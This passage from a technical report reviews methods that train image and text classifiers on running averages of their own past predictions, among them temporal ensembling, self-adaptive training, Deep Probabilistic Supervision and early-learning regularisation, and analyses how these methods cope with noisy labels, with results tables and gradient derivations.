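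The best accuracy changed much less, rising by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and by less than half a point on seven of the nine networks. Cross-entropy can rise sharply while accuracy stays the same, because a more confident network receives a larger penalty for each mistake. Much of the improvement in loss may therefore come from limiting confidence. Label smoothing also limits confidence, without using any predictions, but Aghajanyan did not compare against it.

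On CIFAR-10, SoftTarget lowered the final test loss of a convolutional network from 1.120 to 0.592 when the network had no other regularisation. The benefit shrank as Aghajanyan added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With 80% of units switched off, SoftTarget lowered the final loss only from 0.714 to 0.695. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a residual network's test loss rose from a minimum of 0.254 to 0.347 by the end of ordinary training. With SoftTarget, the loss ended at its minimum of 0.244.

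Aghajanyan also tested whether overfitting erases information about which classes are similar, by computing a matrix of how the predicted probabilities for each pair of classes varied together across the CIFAR-10 training images. After 10 epochs of ordinary training, the strongest association was between cats and dogs. The matrix for an overfitted network had lost much of this structure, while the matrix for a SoftTarget network kept it. Dropout produced a very similar matrix to SoftTarget, so the effect was not specific to the running average, and Aghajanyan concluded that regularisation in general preserves these similarities.

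These experiments each used a single random seed, so they do not show how much the results vary between runs. Aghajanyan chose SoftTarget's settings with a small grid search and reported no validation set separate from the test data. The large differences in loss late in training are probably real despite both problems, but the small differences in accuracy may not be.

### Temporal ensembling

Because Laine and Aila kept the label and the average in separate loss terms, their method can also use unlabelled images, for which only the second term applies. For an image with label y, the loss is

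−log p_y + w · (1/K) Σ_j (p_j − m̂_j)²

where K is the number of classes and m̂ is a corrected version of the running average. The average starts at zero and takes in each epoch's prediction with α = 0.6. After k updates, the weights on the past predictions add up to only 1−α^k, so the average is too small. Dividing it by 1−α^k fixes this. After one epoch, for example, m is 0.4 times the first prediction, and dividing by 0.4 recovers that prediction exactly.

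The weight w is zero in the first epoch, when the average is still empty. It then follows the curve exp[−5(1−T)²], where T rises from 0 to 1 over the first 80 epochs. Halfway through this ramp, w has reached only 29% of its maximum, so the labels dominate early training without a separate burn-in.

Comparison with the Π-model, the simpler of Laine and Aila's two methods, tests averaging directly, because the Π-model applies the same squared difference to two predictions from the same step. The table gives test error rates in percent, averaged over ten runs. All three methods used standard distortions of the training images.

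| Task | Labels only | Π-model | Temporal ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 500 labels | 31.59 | 6.65 | 5.12 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 19.30 | 4.82 | 4.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 34.85 | 12.36 | 12.16 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | 44.56 | 39.19 | 38.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from training the network to make consistent predictions. Averaging adds between 0.2 and 1.5 points and halves the computation, because the network processes each image only once per step. On CIFAR-10, the comparison slightly understates the benefit of averaging because the Π-model could apply the same horizontal flip to both copies of an image, an advantage Laine and Aila estimated at about half a point. The gap was larger when they added 500,000 random unlabelled images to CIFAR-100, with an error of 25.79% for the Π-model and 23.62% for temporal ensembling.

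With every label available, the gains were small. On CIFAR-10 the error fell from 6.05% to 5.60%, and on CIFAR-100 from 26.42% to 26.30%.

Laine and Aila also replaced a share of the SVHN labels with random ones. Ordinary training lost some accuracy even when the share was small, and much more when it reached half. Temporal ensembling was almost unaffected with half the labels random, and still classified over 90% of test images correctly with 80% random. Even at 80%, if the random labels are uniform over the ten digits, about 28% of all labels are still correct, while each wrong digit gets only 8% of the images of a given digit. Laine and Aila suggest that the consistency term groups similar images into clusters, and that the correct labels, which outnumber those for any other digit, then link each cluster to the right digit. They also raised the maximum weight on this term from 300 to 3,000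 for the runs with at least half the labels random. Someone who didn't know the noise level would need another way to choose the weight.

The squared difference has a weakness that cross-entropy does not share. Its derivative with respect to the logit z_j, before dividing by K, is

2p_j[(p_j − m̂_j) − Σ_i p_i(p_i − m̂_i)]

The factor p_j shrinks the gradient for classes with a low predicted probability, and the term in brackets is nearly zero for a class with a probability close to 1. Suppose the network has memorised the wrong label "cat", so that p = (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), while the average is still (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The gradient for the "cat" logit would be 0.93 using cross-entropy with the average as its target, about 17 times the 0.055 given by the squared difference. Laine and Aila nevertheless found that the squared difference worked slightly better in their tests.

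### Self-adaptive training

Huang and colleagues wanted training targets that could correct wrong labels. They noticed that when an ordinary network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, its predictions for the training images became more accurate than the labels it was given. Its accuracy on the true labels peaked at about 80%, while only about 60% of the given labels were correct.

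They rejected a fixed blend of the label and the current prediction, as in bootstrapping, partly because the label's fixed share prevents the true class from ever getting nearly all of the target. Self-adaptive training works as follows:

1. Set each target t to the label and train for 60 epochs.
2. In every later epoch, compute the prediction p for each image and update its target: t ← 0.9t + 0.1p.
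3. Give each example a weight equal to the largest probability in its target.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted cross-entropy, divided by the sum of the weights in the batch.

The update happens before the gradient step, so a tenth of each target is the network's current prediction. If training treats the target as a constant, this part cancels out of the gradient, as in soft bootstrapping, and leaves 0.9 times the difference between the prediction and the old target.

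The weights reduce the influence of examples whose class is in doubt. If the model confidently rejects a label, the example's weight drops from 1 to about 0.52 by the seventh update, when the target gives the label and the model's choice almost equal probability. The weight then rises back towards 1 as the target shifts further towards the model's choice. If the model remains undecided about an example, that example's weight stays low.

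With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, a ResNet-34 reached 92.64% test accuracy, averaged over three runs. Accuracy was 92.49% without the weights and 72.00% without the moving average. The weights made more difference on CIFAR-100, where removing them lowered accuracy by 1.9 points at both 40% and 80% noise.

Huang and colleagues do not state what replaced the moving average in the run that reached 72.00%. It was most likely ordinary training on the noisy labels, because if the targets stay equal to the labels, every weight is 1 and nothing else in the algorithm differs from ordinary training. The results are consistent with this. Label smoothing, which also trains on the noisy labels to the end, reached 71.59%. At 80% noise, training without the moving average reached 28.17% and label smoothing reached 28.19%.

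The 20.6-point gap is therefore probably measured against a network that has memorised its wrong labels. Ordinary training stopped early reached 81.82%, so the gain over a sensible baseline is about 11 points. Neither comparison separates the effect of averaging from the effect of using predictions at all. An experiment that kept the unanchored update but used a single past prediction would separate them, but Huang and colleagues do not report one.

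With 40% of labels randomised, the largest entry in the target at the end of training matched the true class for 94.6% of training images on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet.

In a later, extended version of the work, Huang and colleagues report that ImageNet accuracy with 40% label noise rose from 69.5% to 71.5% on a ResNet-50 and from 70.2% to 73.5% on a ResNet-101. On the original labels, the gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points. The ResNet-50 run on the original labels used α = 0.99 and a burn-in of 50 of its 95 epochs, so each label still contributed about 64% of its target at the end. In such a short run, the target overturns few labels even though it is not anchored to them.

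The extended version also compares the method with the early-learning regularisation of Liu and colleagues. At 40% symmetric noise, self-adaptive training scored 1.2 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points higher on CIFAR-100. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, it scored 2.1 points lower.

With some wrong labels, ordinary training often shows double descent, in which test error falls, rises, then falls again as the network gets wider. Huang and colleagues reproduced this on CIFAR-10 with 15% of labels randomised. With self-adaptive training, the error fell steadily as width increased, which they took as a sign that double descent comes from fitting noise. But they also adjusted the settings to the width, which may explain part of the smoothness. A network a quarter of the standard width had a burn-in of 160 epochs instead of 40, and α = 0.974 instead of 0.9. Networks about ten times smaller than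 the standard one did worse with self-adaptive training than without it, probably because their predictions were too poor to serve as targets.

The running average can also help train a classifier to decline to answer. Huang and colleagues added an extra "abstain" output and kept a running average of the predictions for each image. Training pushes the network towards the image's label if the average still supports it, and towards abstaining otherwise. On a dataset of dogs and cats, after the classifier declined the 20% of test images on which it was least confident, its error on the rest was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the best competing method.

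Storing the targets takes some memory but little computing time. ImageNet requires storing 1,000 probabilities for each of about 1.2 million images, which Huang and colleagues put at 4.47 gigabytes. A training program can keep the targets in ordinary memory or on disk.

### Deep Probabilistic Supervision

Self-adaptive training uses the same memory at every update. Deep Probabilistic Supervision, which Adelöw and colleagues published in December 2025, makes the memory depend on how much evidence the target already contains. Each class has an evidence count, and the target is the list of counts divided by their total. In the experiments with convolutional networks on the smaller datasets, the labelled class starts with a count of 1,000 and the others with zero. After each epoch, the method multiplies all counts by a discount factor d = 0.99 and adds the new prediction, which contributes one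 unit of evidence spread over the classes. If A is the total count, the update is

t ← (dAt + p)/(dA + 1), then A ← dA + 1

In the Bayesian reading, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of class probabilities. The discount gives old predictions less weight because they came from a less trained network.

The large starting count acts much like a burn-in, because early predictions hardly change the target. Adelöw and colleagues describe the method as independent of hard labels after initialisation, since no later step uses them, but with these settings the original label still contributes 61% of the target after 200 epochs. A label that the model confidently rejected would keep a majority of the target for 238 updates. On clean data, the targets therefore refine labels but do not overturn them within a normal run.

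For symmetric label noise, Adelöw and colleagues changed the settings to d = 0.85 and a starting count of 2,000. With these settings, a label the model rejects keeps more than half of the target's weight for 35 updates and falls below 1% after 64. They also sharpened the targets slightly, because noisy labels made them too flat.

On clean data, the method was more accurate than ordinary training in all ten combinations of dataset and network. It was more accurate than Kim and colleagues' PS-KD, which uses a single past prediction, in seven of the ten, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. PS-KD was more accurate in the three CIFAR-10 combinations, by less than 0.2 points. Temporal ensembling stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary training throughout, so averaging over epochs is not enough to improve accuracy on clean data.

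Calibration improved more. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the method cut the expected calibration error from 20–30% to 1–2%. To find out which changes mattered, Adelöw and colleagues started from temporal ensembling and added one component at a time, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Version | Validation accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling | 75.20 | 20.92 |
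| Cross-entropy-type loss instead of squared difference | 78.71 | 15.41 |
| Evidence counts instead of a fixed memory | 77.81 | 1.68 |
| Hard-label term removed | 77.78 | 1.42 |

All of the accuracy gain comes from changing the loss, which is consistent with the squared difference having weak gradients. Adding the evidence counts improves calibration but lowers accuracy by about a point. It also replaces a memory of 0.6 with one that never falls below 0.99, so a longer fixed memory might have some of the same effect. Removing the hard label makes almost no difference on clean data, as expected when the label still dominates the target.

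The results change when labels are wrong. The next table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the best epoch of each run. Using the best epoch favours methods whose accuracy later declines.

| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 10% | Asymmetric 30% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.76 | 81.49 | 63.63 | 90.07 | 85.23 | 80.30 |
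| Temporal ensembling | 93.07 | 90.70 | 72.61 | 94.37 | 92.86 | 90.81 |
| Deep Probabilistic Supervision | 93.39 | 90.71 | 77.50 | 94.18 | 93.20 | 91.65 |

Temporal ensembling did not improve accuracy on clean data, but it adds between 4 and 11 points when labels are noisy. The nine-year-old method nearly matches the new one in every column except 80% symmetric noise. Adelöw and colleagues did not test self-adaptive training, the closest older relative of their method. Huang and colleagues reported that it reached 94.14% at 20% symmetric noise and 78.58% at 80%. Both figures are slightly higher than the new method's, but they come from a larger network and a different training schedule. These results don't clearly show that counting evidence handles wrong labels better than a running average with a fixed memory of 0.9.

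Additional techniques can raise accuracy much further. When Adelöw and colleagues added a loss that trains the model to make the same prediction on heavily distorted copies of each image, accuracy reached 96.9% at 20% symmetric noise and 95.1% at 80%.

### Other recent averages

*Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (Lu and He, 2024) reuses the running-average update from self-adaptive training, with the same burn-in and memory. It then blends each image and its target with those of the most similar training image, giving more weight to whichever is more likely to have a correct label. With this method, a ResNet-34 reached 92.89% on CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise and 86.08% at 80%, the latter 7.5 points above self-adaptive training. Lu and He also used harder noise, because they always changed the chosen labels to a wrong class, whereas Huang and colleagues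 drew new labels at random, which sometimes returns the correct one. The image blending contributes to the gain, so the gain does not measure the effect of the running average alone.

*What Do Students Learn?* (2026) averages predictions by class instead of by image. After an initial phase of training on the labels, the method records how often the network confuses each class with every other class, and keeps a running average of these rates. Every picture of a dog then gets the same soft target, which is used in a loss term added to the usual one for the hard label. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this requires a table of one million numbers, compared with more than a billion if each image has its own average. However, the shared target cannot show that a particular dog looks like a cat or correct an individual wrong label.

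Exponential averaging weights predictions only by age, unlike the validation-based weighting of Corn and Weinshall. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) also weights by quality, but it averages the outputs of a separate network that learns to correct labels. The average includes the original label and gives unreliable corrections less weight. The paper bounds the expected risk of the best combination by that of its best single member, so the combination should do no worse than the original labels. A fixed exponential average has no such guarantee, because it gives good and bad predictions of the same age equal weight.

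## What the targets do on mislabelled examples

A target built from past predictions can correct a wrong label only if the model predicts the right class before it fits the wrong one. Image classifiers usually do this when labels are corrupted at random. Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-34 with ordinary cross-entropy. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels. Liu and colleagues call these two phases early learning and memorisation.

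They drew each flipped label at random from all ten classes, so at a nominal noise rate of 40%, about 36% of the labels are wrong. Brown, Schifferer and DiPietro (2021), in *Robust Temporal Ensembling for Learning with Noisy Labels*, point out that many studies define noise this way.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measures memorisation in a small fully connected network on MNIST. As the network fitted more of the wrong labels, its predictions for the training digits carried more information about those labels. Its predictions for held-out digits with freshly drawn wrong labels carried almost no information about those labels, as expected if a network memorises random mistakes one by one.

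A network's internal representations also follow the true classes at first. Lu and He looked at the layer just before the output, early in training on CIFAR-10. At 40% noise, 88.96% of the mislabelled images lay among images of their true class, and at 60% noise, 82.8% did.

### A theorem for two clusters

Liu and colleagues proved that a much simpler model goes through the same phases. Its inputs are d-dimensional points drawn from two round Gaussian clusters centred at v and −v, where v has length 1. A point's true class is the cluster it came from. With probability Δ, a coin flip replaces a point's label, so a fraction Δ/2 of the labels is wrong. A linear classifier with a softmax output trains on all n points at once, using gradient descent on the cross-entropy. The best boundary between the clusters is perpendicular to v.

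The theorem assumes that Δ is below 1 and that the spread of each cluster, measured in any one direction, is below a constant that depends only on Δ. It also assumes that d/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. At Δ = 0.4, for example, 1,000 points would need between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. As n and d grow, the probability approaches 1 that there is a time T with these properties:

1. Until T, every gradient step has a substantial component along v. Accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against their true classes, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%.
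2. Between the start and T, the difference p − y shrinks on average for correctly labelled points and grows for mislabelled ones.
3. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

At the start, the classifier gives both classes a probability near one half, so every point has a similar influence on the gradient. Correctly labelled points push the classifier towards v and mislabelled ones push it away. Most labels are correct, so the net push is towards v, and the random deviations of individual points largely cancel out.

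As a simplified example, let Δ = 0.4, so that 20% of the labels are wrong, and suppose the model gives the true class of every point the same probability q. The correct labels together push with strength 0.8(1−q) and the wrong ones with strength 0.2q. At q = 0.5 these strengths are 0.4 and 0.1. They are equal at q = 0.8, and above that the wrong labels push harder.

Learning v further would then no longer reduce the loss, but the classifier can still use the random deviations to do so. In high dimensions, each point's deviation is nearly perpendicular to v and to the other points' deviations, so the classifier can change its output for one mislabelled point with little effect on the rest. When d/n exceeds 1 − Δ/2, some flat boundary almost certainly separates the points exactly according to their given labels, and gradient descent eventually finds one.

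Lu and He measured the same reversal in a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise. Gradients from correctly labelled images dominated early in training, and those from mislabelled images dominated later.

The argument depends on the true class being the most common label among similar examples. Baygorrea and Gomes tested the opposite extreme by giving every MNIST digit a random incorrect label. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned not to predict the true class.

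### Early-learning regularisation

The theorem suggests two aims for a better loss: to keep the gradients from correctly labelled examples large, and to cancel those from wrong labels. Early-learning regularisation (ELR) tries to do both by adding a term to the cross-entropy with the original label:

loss = −Σ_k y_k log p_k + λ log(1 − ⟨p, m⟩), where ⟨p, m⟩ = Σ_k p_k m_k

Here m is the running average of the model's predictions for the example, and λ sets the strength of the term. The sum ⟨p, m⟩ approaches 1 only when the prediction p and the average m both give nearly all their probability to the same class. The logarithm then becomes strongly negative, so training can lower the loss by making p and m agree. Because m starts at zero, the term is weak in the first epochs. With a memory of 0.7, m is only 0.3p after the first update.

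Training treats m as a constant. Raising the logit z_c changes ⟨p, m⟩ at the rate p_c(m_c − ⟨p, m⟩), so the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole loss as p − y + λg, with

g_c = p_c(⟨p, m⟩ − m_c) / (1 − ⟨p, m⟩)

⟨p, m⟩ is the average of the entries of m, weighted by the current prediction p. If class c has an entry in m above that average, g_c is negative and gradient descent raises the class's logit. Gradient descent lowers the logits of classes whose entries are below the average.

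Take two classes, dog and cat, and a photograph of a dog with the wrong label "cat". Let p = (0.7, 0.3) and m = (0.9, 0.1). The cross-entropy gradient for "dog" is 0.70, which lowers the dog logit. An anchored target with γ = 0.5 is (0.45, 0.55), which leaves a gradient of 0.25, still in the wrong direction. For ELR, ⟨p, m⟩ = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, so

g_dog = 0.7 × (0.66 − 0.9) / 0.34 ≈ −0.49

The total is 0.70 − 0.49λ. It becomes negative, and so raises the dog logit, once λ exceeds about 1.4.

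The same term strengthens the gradient from a correct label. If the label is "dog", the cross-entropy gradient is −0.30, and ELR makes it −0.30 − 0.49λ. The next table adds two later stages of training and keeps the average at m = (0.9, 0.1). It gives the gradient for the true class's logit, so a negative number means that training raises that logit.

| Label and prediction for "dog" | Label alone | Anchored target, γ = 0.5 | ELR, λ = 1 | ELR, λ = 3 |
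|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, 0.70 | +0.70 | +0.25 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Correct label, 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.79 | −1.78 |
| Correct label, 0.98 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.43 |
| Wrong label already memorised, 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.43 | +0.002 | −0.03 |

In the third row, the label alone provides almost no signal because the model has already learned the example. ELR keeps the signal large, which stops the wrong labels from dominating the total gradient. In the last row, g_c is tiny because it contains the factor p_c, and the model already gives the true class little probability. ELR can therefore prevent memorisation but is slow to undo it, whereas an anchored target produces a strong gradient back towards "dog" as long as the average still favours that class.

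At λ = 1, ELR's extra term can shrink a wrong label's push against the true class but cannot reverse it. The wrong label contributes a gradient of exactly p_c for the true class, and the size of g_c is always less than p_c because m_c cannot exceed 1. Reversing the push requires λ greater than 1. Liu and colleagues chose λ on a validation set, settling on 3 for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, 7 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10. In the last case, the model can learn a mislabelled image's true class only from other images, through the weights that all images share.

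### Why the authors rejected a simpler penalty

A more obvious way to pull predictions towards the average is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. With m held constant, the penalty has the same gradient as a second cross-entropy term, so together with the label it amounts to an anchored target:

(p − y) + λ(p − m) = (1+λ)(p − t), where t = (1−γ)y + γm and γ = λ/(1+λ)

Liu and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. With a small λ, the network memorised the wrong labels much as in ordinary training. A larger λ delayed memorisation but did not prevent it. The network first overfitted its own early estimates, whether right or wrong.

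They attribute the failure to the sign of p − m. A running average usually lags behind a model that is growing more confident, so the true class has a lower probability in m than in p. The penalty then lowers the model's probability for the true class, as in the third row of the table. In ELR, the sign depends on how the entries of m compare with one another, so the probability of the class with the largest entry in m keeps rising.

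This explanation is incomplete, because self-adaptive training also uses cross-entropy towards averaged predictions and resists the same kind of noise. In its targets, however, the label's share decays. The main problem with the penalty may therefore be that the label's share is fixed. With a fixed share, when the prediction moves towards the target, the average follows, and the next target is closer to the label.

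Removing the penalty does not work either. When Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the model's predictions during ordinary cross-entropy training, the average eventually fitted the wrong labels.

### Results and ablation

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The CIFAR results are averages over five draws of the noise.

| Training set | Cross-entropy | ELR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric noise | 81.88 | 89.15 |
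| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric noise | 53.82 | 73.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric noise | 80.11 | 90.12 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric noise | 48.20 | 68.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 42.74 | 73.26 |
| Clothing1M | 69.10 | 72.87 |

A learning rate that repeatedly falls and resets also raised ELR's accuracy from 89.15% to 91.43% at 40% symmetric label noise, and from 73.86% to 80.69% at 80%.

The gain on Clothing1M, whose labelling mistakes come from real shopping websites, is only 3.8 points. Part of it may not come from the targets, because Liu and colleagues balanced the given labels across classes in each batch and took the cross-entropy figure from earlier work. The network was also pretrained on ImageNet and trained on Clothing1M for only ten short epochs, so it had less opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

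ELR+ adds three techniques to ELR. The first uses a running average of the model's weights to make the predictions that go into the targets. The second trains two networks, each of which supplies the other's targets. The third is mixup, which trains on blends of two images and of their labels. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each combination.

| Networks | Mixup | Weight averaging | 40% symmetric noise | 80% symmetric noise |
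|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 90.83 | 72.54 |
| 1 | no | yes | 92.09 | 76.50 |
| 1 | yes | no | 91.05 | 81.43 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 93.04 | 87.23 |
| 2 | no | no | 91.86 | 73.49 |
| 2 | no | yes | 92.95 | 80.13 |
| 2 | yes | no | 93.51 | 84.75 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 93.68 | 88.62 |

All three together add less than 3 points at 40% noise and 16 at 80%, where mixup alone accounts for 9. The second network by itself adds about 1 point at either noise level. Some of that gain may not come from the targets, since ELR+ also averages the two networks' outputs at test time, and averaging two classifiers generally improves accuracy.

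A separate test replaced ELR's running average with the current prediction. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, accuracy dropped to 38%, compared with about 86% in the main results. With m = p, the extra term favours whichever class the model currently ranks highest, so it can strengthen a guess even when an average over several epochs would have favoured another class.

On Clothing1M, ELR+ reached 74.81% accuracy, against 74.76% for DivideMix, a method that trains two networks and discards the labels it flags as likely to be wrong. Training on CIFAR-10 took 2.3 hours with ELR+ and 5.4 hours with DivideMix. Both methods were also used to train networks on 50 classes of WebVision, a set of images collected from the web. Their accuracy was similar on WebVision's own test images, but on ImageNet photographs of the same classes DivideMix reached 75.20% and ELR+ reached 70.29%.

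### How far the theory reaches

The theorem describes ordinary cross-entropy training of a linear model on randomly flipped labels. It does not cover deep networks or ELR, whose training dynamics Liu and colleagues left as an open problem.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, extended the two phases to a two-layer convolutional network. Each input consists of a signal, which depends on the true class, and a patch of random noise. In the first phase, the network classifies all the correctly labelled examples correctly and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. In the second, it uses the noise patches to fit a constant fraction of the wrong labels.

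They also proved that the test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities when the test examples contain noise patches from the training set. They use these patches to represent irrelevant features, such as backgrounds, that recur in new images. The analysis still flips labels without regard to the input.

Memorising wrong labels can reduce accuracy even when the model is simple. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies linear classification of Gaussian clusters with flipped labels. For a broad class of cluster shapes, gradient descent stopped at the right time achieves the best error rate that any classifier could guarantee. A linear classifier that fits every training label can need exponentially more examples to do as well. The right stopping time depends on information practitioners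 don't have, which is one reason to prefer a method that doesn't need early stopping.

Memorisation may not always be harmful. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 CIFAR-10 pictures, and added 1,400 pictures of cars with random cat or dog labels. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network fitted the cars. In large convolutional networks it hardly fell, and the best accuracy came after the network had fitted every random label. The result was similar when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

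They proved that either outcome is possible for a simpler model with fixed features. Which outcome occurs depends on the balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that fits individual examples. They did not explain how large networks arrive at a favourable balance.

Their result conflicts with the late decline that Huang and colleagues saw in a ResNet-34 trained with 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised. The two tasks differ in the number of classes and the amount of noise, so size alone probably does not make memorisation harmless. ELR is less useful where fitting wrong labels does not harm the network's performance.

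The order of the two phases is not universal either. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers, computing each gradient from the whole training set. The networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, and a three-layer network on MNIST behaved similarly. The paper attributes this order to the larger gradient that each wrong label can produce. Computing gradients from the whole training set cannot be the only cause, because the theorem of Liu and colleagues also assumes this but has the opposite result.

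### When the mistakes depend on the image

People rarely choose wrong labels at random. They are more likely to call a dog a cat if the picture is blurred or the dog looks like a cat. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise, because the chance of an error depends on the individual example as well as its class.

Systematic labelling mistakes threaten early learning because they form a pattern. Random mistakes have no visible feature in common, so they partly cancel out and the network can fit them only one by one. But if annotators often label small, pointed-eared dogs as cats, the network can learn that pattern as early as it learns the correct ones, and the running average of its predictions will then contain the error from the start.

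Some theory also covers label errors that are not random flips. *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) considers labels produced by a model trained on a different kind of data. The errors concentrate near the boundary between classes, and some inputs can be almost certain to receive a wrong label. The paper proves that a linear classifier still goes through an early phase of predicting mislabelled examples correctly, and it uses ELR to make use of this phase.

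Experiments also find early learning under some kinds of instance-dependent noise. In *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025), ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 40% synthetic noise of this kind reached a best accuracy of 83.49%, so the network was right far more often than its training labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tracked a measure of how many independent directions the training gradients occupy on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by paid online annotators. The measure rose and then collapsed, as it did with random noise, and still gave early warning of memorisation.

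But in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found that a network memorised human labelling errors more easily than synthetic ones. They compared the human labels in CIFAR-10N with synthetic noise that matched the rate of confusion between each pair of classes. They attribute the difference to annotators making mistakes on misleading images.

*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) examined how much a network's prediction of an example's label depends on having trained on that example. More human labelling errors than synthetic ones were predictable without that training. For these images, the network would choose the wrong class even without the label, so its own predictions cannot correct the mistake. However, other human errors required more memorisation than synthetic ones did.

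ELR+ still works fairly well on CIFAR-10N. *ε-Softmax* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 94.83% on the version with about 9% wrong labels and 91.09% on the version with about 40%. Two other methods in the same comparison reached only about 83% on the noisier version. With synthetic noise, ELR+ reached 94.8% at a nominal 50% symmetric noise and 93.0% at 40% asymmetric noise, also at the best epoch, so human errors appear to lower its accuracy by a few points. On the equivalent version of CIFAR-100, with 40% of labels wrong, *XMix* (2026) reports 66.7% for ELR+ and 71.1% for DivideMix.

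The targets fail most clearly on text. For *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected 502,310 product titles from an online marketplace with 5,692 categories. Of these products, 15% were listed in the wrong category, and experts supplied the right one. A typical mistake is a ceiling dome listed as a pendant lamp. The researchers also made versions of the dataset with synthetic label errors at the same 15% rate, and fine-tuned the same pretrained language model on each.

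| Source of the wrong labels | Cross-entropy | ELR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.85 | 74.81 |
| Random category | 71.97 | 72.15 |
| Next category in the list | 71.92 | 73.21 |
| Neighbouring category in the product hierarchy | 71.77 | 73.07 |
| Categories that the model tends to confuse | 70.75 | 72.02 |
| Real mistakes | 63.71 | 63.72 |

ELR was the best of the tested methods on all three kinds of class-dependent noise, but it gave no improvement on real labelling mistakes. Those mistakes lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by 11 points, compared with 3 for random ones.

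Rączkowska and colleagues then examined mislabelled products held out of training. With random errors, the model almost never predicted a product's incorrect label. With real errors, it predicted the incorrect label for a growing share of these products as training went on, reaching as much as 70%, even with ELR and similar methods. Since the model had never seen these products, it must have learned the sellers' mistakes as a general rule.

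A later benchmark found that the kind of noise also matters for other methods. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, blurred or otherwise degraded images and had a group of classifiers label them, so that each mistake had a known visual cause. At similar noise rates, DivideMix and Co-teaching, which use early predictions to find suspicious labels, failed on these mistakes in ways they did not when the mistakes came from unreliable classifiers.

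In the marketplace data, the errors were also unevenly distributed. Sellers often listed safety shoes as ankle boots or derby shoes, and all-season tyres as summer tyres. In many categories, more than half of the products that belonged there had another label. The correct label may then no longer be the most common one for similar products, and the model can learn the wrong label early in training.

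## How fast training converges, and to what

Whether a wrong label persists depends on what training converges to and whether the run is long enough to converge. This section uses a simple mathematical model to calculate both for a single continuous run. The calculation is original to this report, although published analyses contain parts of it. It assumes a squared loss, no penalty on the weights, and a linearised network, one whose predictions change in proportion to small changes in its weights.

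Under these assumptions, the network's predictions for the training examples split into independent patterns, or directions. One direction might raise the "dog" output for every dog and lower it for every cat. Another might change the output for one blurred photograph and hardly affect the rest. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes ordinary training as shrinking the error along each direction by a fixed factor at every gradient step, with the factor differing between directions. The network first learns patterns shared by many examples. Random label errors fall mostly in directions where the error shrinks slowly, so the network fits them late.

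### An anchored target delays the label

For one direction, let u be the network's prediction, m the running average and y the label. Measuring time in epochs and writing a prime for the rate of change,

u′ = −k(u − (1−γ)y − γm)

m′ = (u − m)/τ

The bracket in the first equation is the prediction minus an anchored target, and the constant k is the learning speed. When the model trains on labels alone, a fraction e^(−ks) of the error remains after s epochs, so a direction with k = 1 takes about one epoch to learn and a direction with k = 0.01 takes about 100. The time constant τ is roughly 1/(1−α), or 10 epochs at α = 0.9 and 100 at α = 0.99.

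At a resting point neither quantity changes, so the second equation requires u = m and the first reduces to (1−γ)(u − y) = 0. The only resting point is u = m = y, so the running average affects how long training takes but not where it ends.

The distance from this point decays at two rates, the solutions r of

r² − (k + 1/τ)r + (1−γ)k/τ = 0

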